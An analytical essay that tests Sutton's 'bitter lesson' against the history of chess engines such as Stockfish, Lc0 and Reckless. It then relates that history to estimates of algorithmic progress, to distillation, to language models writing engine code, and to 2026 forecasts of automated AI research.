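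On the narrowest reading of the bitter lesson, hand-written knowledge about which positions are good stops being useful once a program can learn it. Chess strongly supports this. The network's lead over Stockfish's hand-written evaluation grew with time, and when the developers deleted the old code, Stockfish lost almost no playing strength. The main exception, a small one, is that hand-designed formulas still adjust the network's score.

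Rogers points out that Sutton's essay covers the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, but not human knowledge in the training data. This is a large loophole for language models, because people wrote the text they train on. It matters less in chess, where programs can generate as many games as they need, choose which positions to learn from and rely on the results. Some human judgement reached Stockfish's first network indirectly, but chess is still an unusually clean test of this reading. Its plentiful, reliable data also makes it a poor guide to fields where data is scarce or unreliable.

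The broadest reading of the bitter lesson is that any structure people build for one domain will lose to general methods as computation grows. This has not happened in chess. By the rule of thumb Sutton used in his interview with Sequoia Capital, computing power doubles every 18 months. At that rate, it would have grown tenfold in the five years between Stockfish's first final against Lc0 with a neural evaluation and their most recent final, in 2025. Stockfish's lead held steady or grew slightly over that period, but on this reading it should have shrunk.

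A tenfold increase may be too small to settle the matter. Speech recognition, one of Sutton's examples, took decades. In the 1970s, statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and much later deep learning, which relies even less on human knowledge, overtook the statistical models. Stockfish could be a similar halfway stage, but anyone who argues this should say how much more computation the next stage will need, because otherwise the prediction can never be shown to be wrong.

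Matches against Lc0 can't settle the question either, because the two engines differ in many ways besides their search rules. A direct test would have to replace those rules in Stockfish itself and measure the effect at several thinking times. The broad reading is wrong as a description of chess up to 2026, but it remains untested as a prediction about chess with a thousand times more computation.

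The essay can also be read as advice to researchers to use their limited time on methods that improve with computation. This seems mostly right in chess. The largest single improvement in Stockfish's recent history came from replacing human judgement with learning, which made years of work on the old evaluation obsolete. Fishtest, which is close to what the essay calls a meta-method, was also worth building because it turns donated computation into better play, whatever the next idea is.

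But the advice is misleading if it means that nobody should write domain-specific rules. Reckless overtook Lc0 in under two years with a small team and a hybrid design, so working on chess-specific search was a good use of time for someone who wanted a stronger engine. Sutton's warning that time spent on one approach is time taken from the other also applies less to open-source chess. Lc0's volunteers worked on self-play while Stockfish's worked on search, and Stockfish could use the results of both. Nielsen observes that people who make hybrids have often specialised in one of the purer approaches before. A single laboratory with a fixed budget would have had to choose how much of each to fund. The chess record doesn't show what the best division would have been, because nobody has measured how many hours of human work went into each Elo point.

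## What do hybrid engines imply for forecasts of AI progress?

A reader who took Sutton's essay as a forecast for chess in 2019 would have picked Lc0 over Stockfish. Lc0 did beat Stockfish in TCEC finals in 2019 and 2020. Stockfish then won twelve seasons in a row, as Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports.

The mistaken view lasted well into that run. In July 2021 a commenter on Christiano's proposal, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, wrote that the strongest engines were "MuZero-like". MuZero is DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero and isn't given the rules of the game. The commenter admitted to knowing Go engines better than chess engines, and the claim was roughly right for Go. In chess, however, Stockfish with its neural evaluation had by then beaten Lc0 in two consecutive finals.

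AlphaZero combined a learned evaluation with a much simpler search than conventional engines used, so its victory over Stockfish didn't show which difference was responsible. All the leading engines later adopted learned evaluation, but only Lc0 and its relatives kept the simple search. Separate forecasts about the two parts could therefore have been right even where a forecast about the whole program was wrong.

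### Isozaki's forecast

In 2019, Motohiro Isozaki, who wrote the shogi engine YaneuraOu, made a forecast of that kind. *Stockfish NNUE*, a reference page that calls the prediction "unbelievable", reports that Isozaki said NNUE could add around 100 Elo to Stockfish. In YaneuraOu's *3 technologies in shogi AI that could be used for chess AI* (2020), written after the switch, Isozaki gives the original figure as 100 to 200.

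The developers' first tests in August 2020 measured a gain of about 90 Elo. The gain reached roughly 100 later that month, when Stockfish began to use its old evaluation for lopsided positions. Isozaki's forecast was therefore almost exactly right if it was 100, and a little high if it was 100 to 200. Chess players were less prepared for the result. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, called it arguably the biggest development in computer chess since AlphaZero.

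Isozaki had unusually good evidence that NNUE would help Stockfish. In the guide *Stockfish NNUE*, Isozaki explains that shogi programmers had been borrowing ideas from Stockfish's search for about five years, because shogi and chess play alike. They couldn't borrow its evaluation, so they developed their own. By 2019 they had seen what NNUE did for a search much like Stockfish's, and Isozaki only had to assume that the effect would carry over to chess.

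In August 2020 Isozaki proposed three more ideas from shogi, which might add another 100 to 200 Elo according to the reference page. They were to tune all the search settings together by automatic optimisation, to use different evaluation functions in different phases of the game, and to generate opening books automatically. Stockfish's developers tune many parameters at once with SPSA, and in 2021 they gave the network separate later layers for different numbers of pieces. Opening books are little use at TCEC, where the organisers choose the openings. Nobody has separated the effect of these ideas from that of other changes, so this second forecast can't be scored.

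Isozaki also warned in YaneuraOu that training a network on deeper and deeper searches soon stops being worthwhile, because each small gain in rating takes exponentially more computation. The warning held up well. A year later, Stockfish's developers were training on evaluations from Lc0.

One successful forecast is weak evidence about forecasting, particularly since people remember it because it came true. Outside chess, deep networks replaced the older approach in Go, but NeuroSAT's successors haven't displaced clause learning in logic solvers, despite hopes that they would. A breakthrough by a general method seems to be weak evidence that the whole program it beats will be replaced, but better evidence that the part it does better will be, which in Stockfish was the hand-written evaluation.

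### Splitting progress into computation and algorithms

Before running the experiments that Christiano had asked for, Hippke predicted that algorithms would account for about 70% of the improvement in chess engines over 25 years, plus or minus ten percentage points. Hippke's comparison of Rebel with Stockfish 13 gave 77%, while Carlini's ratings give 37% to 63%.

Forecasters make the same split for language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names computation, algorithms and data as the three drivers of progress, and estimates that training computation for the most demanding models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, models in 2030 could use about 3,000 times as much as those in early 2026.

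Algorithmic progress is harder to observe. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways to measure it: how much less computation a model needs to reach a fixed level of ability, and how much more ability a fixed amount of computation produces. The best-known estimate uses the first measure. Ho and colleagues concluded in 2024 that language models had become about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023.

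Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where that factor came from. They define the gain from a new training method as a function f(C) of the computation C. If the old method reaches a given level of performance with C, the new one needs C / f(C). Earlier work mostly treated f as a constant, but it may grow with C.

They first removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it needed. Most of the improvements reduced computation by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the switch to transformers from LSTMs (the networks that processed text before them), multiply to 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9 because the improvements overlapped. Adding generous estimates from other work for data, tokenizers (which cut text into pieces) and mixture-of-experts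 designs (which use only part of the network at a time) brought the total to about 76, nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

Scale explains most of the shortfall. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the transformer's advantage was 7.9 times at an easy target and 29 times at a harder one. They extrapolated this trend to the training budgets of 2023:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
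|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

The second row is the switch from the "Kaplan" rule of 2020 to the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, under which developers increase a model's size and its training data in equal proportion. The first two rows make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For someone training with only 10^16 operations, the total could be as low as 20×, less than the 32× hardware gain that Moore's law gives over ten years.

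The 352× figure is a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, fewer than the first layer of Stockfish's network has. Few people have studied how best to scale an LSTM, so better settings could shrink the gap. The 22,000× figure is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting a bias in the data could cut it by about a factor of ten, to below their own total. Their study also stops in 2023, so it leaves out the gains from training models to reason at length. Ho and Berg estimate that those gains are equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though the models take more computation to run.

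If a method's advantage grows with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose developers train a mixture-of-experts transformer on a larger budget every year without changing the method. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

This matters for forecasts in which AI takes over AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the usual model as

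C = A · T,

where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training computation. In this model a hundredfold improvement in algorithms makes capability a hundred times greater at once. The paper considers the model misspecified and sets an extreme alternative beside it, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computation to use them. If there is enough for a fivefold improvement, a hundredfold leap delivers a factor of five, and the remaining factor of 20 has to wait. With training computation growing five times a year, the wait is almost two years.

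Chess looks less dependent on scale. On Carlini's 1996 computer, the tuned port of Stockfish was about 850 Elo stronger than the 1996 version of Crafty, so today's methods work on very little hardware. But this result measures something different from that of Gundlach and colleagues, who limited the computation for training. Carlini limited only the computation for playing and used a network that was already trained.

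Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose advantage grows with scale may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small experiment. Stockfish's developers face the same problem, because Fishtest starts with fast games and would discard an idea that helps only in a long search. The measured gain from Stockfish's threat inputs rose with thinking time, and a slightly weaker version might have failed the first test.

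### Cheap copies of expensive models

Stockfish's small network is trained to imitate Lc0's evaluations, so small specialised systems in other fields might also be able to keep up with the largest models by copying them. In chess, the copying takes little compute. Two A100 graphics cards running Lc0's current network, together scoring 50,000 positions a second, would need 23 days to score 100 billion positions, roughly the number used to train Stockfish 18's network. Generating the self-play games for one of Lc0's large transformers took up to 60 trillion network evaluations, or 600 times as many.

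Stockfish's copied neural evaluation does well because a search corrects its mistakes. DeepMind's searchless network, which was trained to imitate Stockfish, finished about 400 Elo behind it. Copies that take little compute to run are therefore most likely to keep up in fields where a tool that takes equally little, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, can catch their errors.

They also need a teacher. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that new algorithms have helped developers with large budgets far more than those with small ones, whose progress has been closer to the rate of hardware improvement. Distillation avoids this limit by letting small developers copy results that only a large budget could produce. Lc0's volunteers share their data with Stockfish, but a company that sells access to its best model has a reason to stop competitors from copying it.

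Prices give some evidence of how cheap small general models have become. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reports that OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model to $0.20 per million tokens (pieces of text) of input and $1.20 per million of output. Anthropic's cheapest model at the time, Claude Haiku 4.5, cost $1 and $5. We can't tell from these prices how far a small model trails the best one, or whether distillation is why it is cheap.

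In chess itself, even a hobbyist's engine would crush the best general models. But a general model can also write such an engine.

### Language models as engine programmers

Hogarth's Sable is the clearest example. Hogarth worked with Claude in an ordinary chat window rather than letting an agent work on its own, though Claude could compile its code and play test games in its own sandbox. The network went through four generations of training, each using the previous network to score new positions. Hogarth estimated Sable's rating from 640 games against four engines of known strength.

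In an independent test, a forum user placed Sable about 460 Elo below Stockfish 18. Each engine played only 72 games, so the margin of error is large, but the gap agrees with Hogarth's estimate of 3200. Every search technique that Hogarth lists, from null-move pruning to late-move reductions, was already well known. The 460 points roughly measure what better data and years of testing on Fishtest add to those published ideas.

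Uri Blass asked in the same thread which techniques Claude had suggested and which had come from Hogarth. The answer matters for forecasting because a model that picks good techniques unprompted could replace more of the programmer's work than one that follows instructions. Another user dismissed the approach as stealing code and mixing it together, although Hogarth says no code came from another engine.

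Improving Stockfish is harder. In July 2025 Matovic wrote that a language model couldn't contribute to it because nobody had built a system that would let a model propose, implement and test ideas, but thought such a system was feasible. Triller was already building one, as Matovic and colleagues discuss, and about two weeks later Triller's system had produced the change that passed Fishtest's long test.

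The one success among about 500 candidates was probably a real improvement, but one is too few to estimate a success rate. Triller initially reported that three candidates had passed the short test. A change that does nothing has about a 1% chance of passing the long test, and the short test is probably no stricter, so luck alone could have produced three passes. The long test is better evidence, because if only those three had gone on to it and all of them did nothing, one would have passed about 3% of the time.

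By November 2026 language models were doing much more of this work. Carlini used Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 for the ports to the Pentium Pro, and he says that "I wrote" in his article means he asked a model to write it. Porting Stockfish to a processor without vector instructions and then adapting it to gain 350 Elo is specialised engineering that few people would have paid for.

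Outside chess, there is some evidence that models can go beyond known techniques. Sakana AI reports that its agent won a four-hour live programming contest on an optimisation problem, with an algorithm that beat the solution the organisers had in mind. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a coding agent whose algorithms now run in critical parts of Google's infrastructure. OpenAI, quoted by Willison, says that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the core code that runs its models, and that this and related work cut the cost of serving them by 20%. These are companies' accounts of their own products, and they all concern problems where a program can measure the result.

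Such work changes what a hybrid's victory implies about the need for human experts. When people had to write every rule, a win for engineered structure suggested that experts would stay necessary. If computation can do the engineering, as it did for the specialised SAT solvers that cost $37 each, a forecaster could correctly predict that engineered systems will keep winning but wrongly conclude that the experts who build them will keep their jobs.

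Testing may then be the scarce resource. At Fishtest's average time per game, the long test alone took about 223 days of processor time to confirm that Triller's change gained one Elo. A model that produced a hundred times as many ideas would need far more games to sort the good ones from the bad, unless the ideas were also better. It might instead learn to predict which changes will pass, roughly as experienced contributors do.

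Lc0 could benefit from the same models, since they can propose new networks as well as new search rules. But a new network usually has to be trained before it can be tested, while a search rule can be tested in games right away, so the models may help hybrids sooner. A single good change to the network could still add more playing strength than dozens of search rules, as Lc0's switch to transformers did.

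### How far games resemble AI research

Chess has exact rules, games that computers can play quickly, and a score that everyone accepts. Fishtest depends on all three. If the rules were uncertain, its games might reward the wrong play, and if each game took a week or needed a human judge, nobody could detect an improvement of one Elo. Few areas of science or business have similar advantages. Even in games, the score can miss something important. Amateurs could beat KataGo by encircling its stones, a weakness that its rating did not reveal.

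Chess may also be unrepresentative of fields with clear scores. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that chess is selected for its long, steady history of progress, which a problem solved by one breakthrough would lack. By that argument, chess understates how suddenly progress can come. Grace worried about the opposite bias. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reports that she advised treating her estimates for chess and other fields as "optimistic", partly because problems that improve quickly attract more attention and are easier to measure. Both biases are plausible, and the chess data don't show which is larger.

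Christiano wrote that if doubling research effort doubled performance in several different kinds of software, he would expect something similar for neural networks. If that return turned out to be rare, he would be more sceptical. This is reasonable, and it means that solvers for logic and optimisation deserve as much weight as chess engines.

Two positions published on 10 November 2026 show where that data point is useful. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moves the group's forecasts sharply earlier. All its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

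Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect capabilities to improve quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* they argue that changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly AI has effects. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones.

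The chess record is entirely on the verifiable side of that divide. It supports the expectation, which both groups could accept, that AI will do well at engineering wherever tests are easy to run. It can't show whether the chasm is growing, because Fishtest has no open-ended tasks to compare, and it provides no evidence about how fast organisations change.

It bears more directly on the step in the AI Futures Project's argument from automated research to faster progress. Some AI research, like work on Stockfish, has a clear score. Examples are making a model's code run faster and reducing the computation needed to reach a given accuracy. For that kind of work, chess suggests that models will soon supply plenty of usable changes, and that the time and computation needed to test them will then limit the pace. Gundlach and colleagues would add that the most valuable changes may prove useful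 only in large, expensive training runs. They name *AI 2027* among the forecasts that assume smooth efficiency gains regardless of scale.

Researchers have no equivalent of Fishtest for deciding which question to study or whether a surprising result means anything. The forecast for 2027 depends heavily on how much of a top researcher's work consists of such judgments, and we can't measure that share from chess matches.
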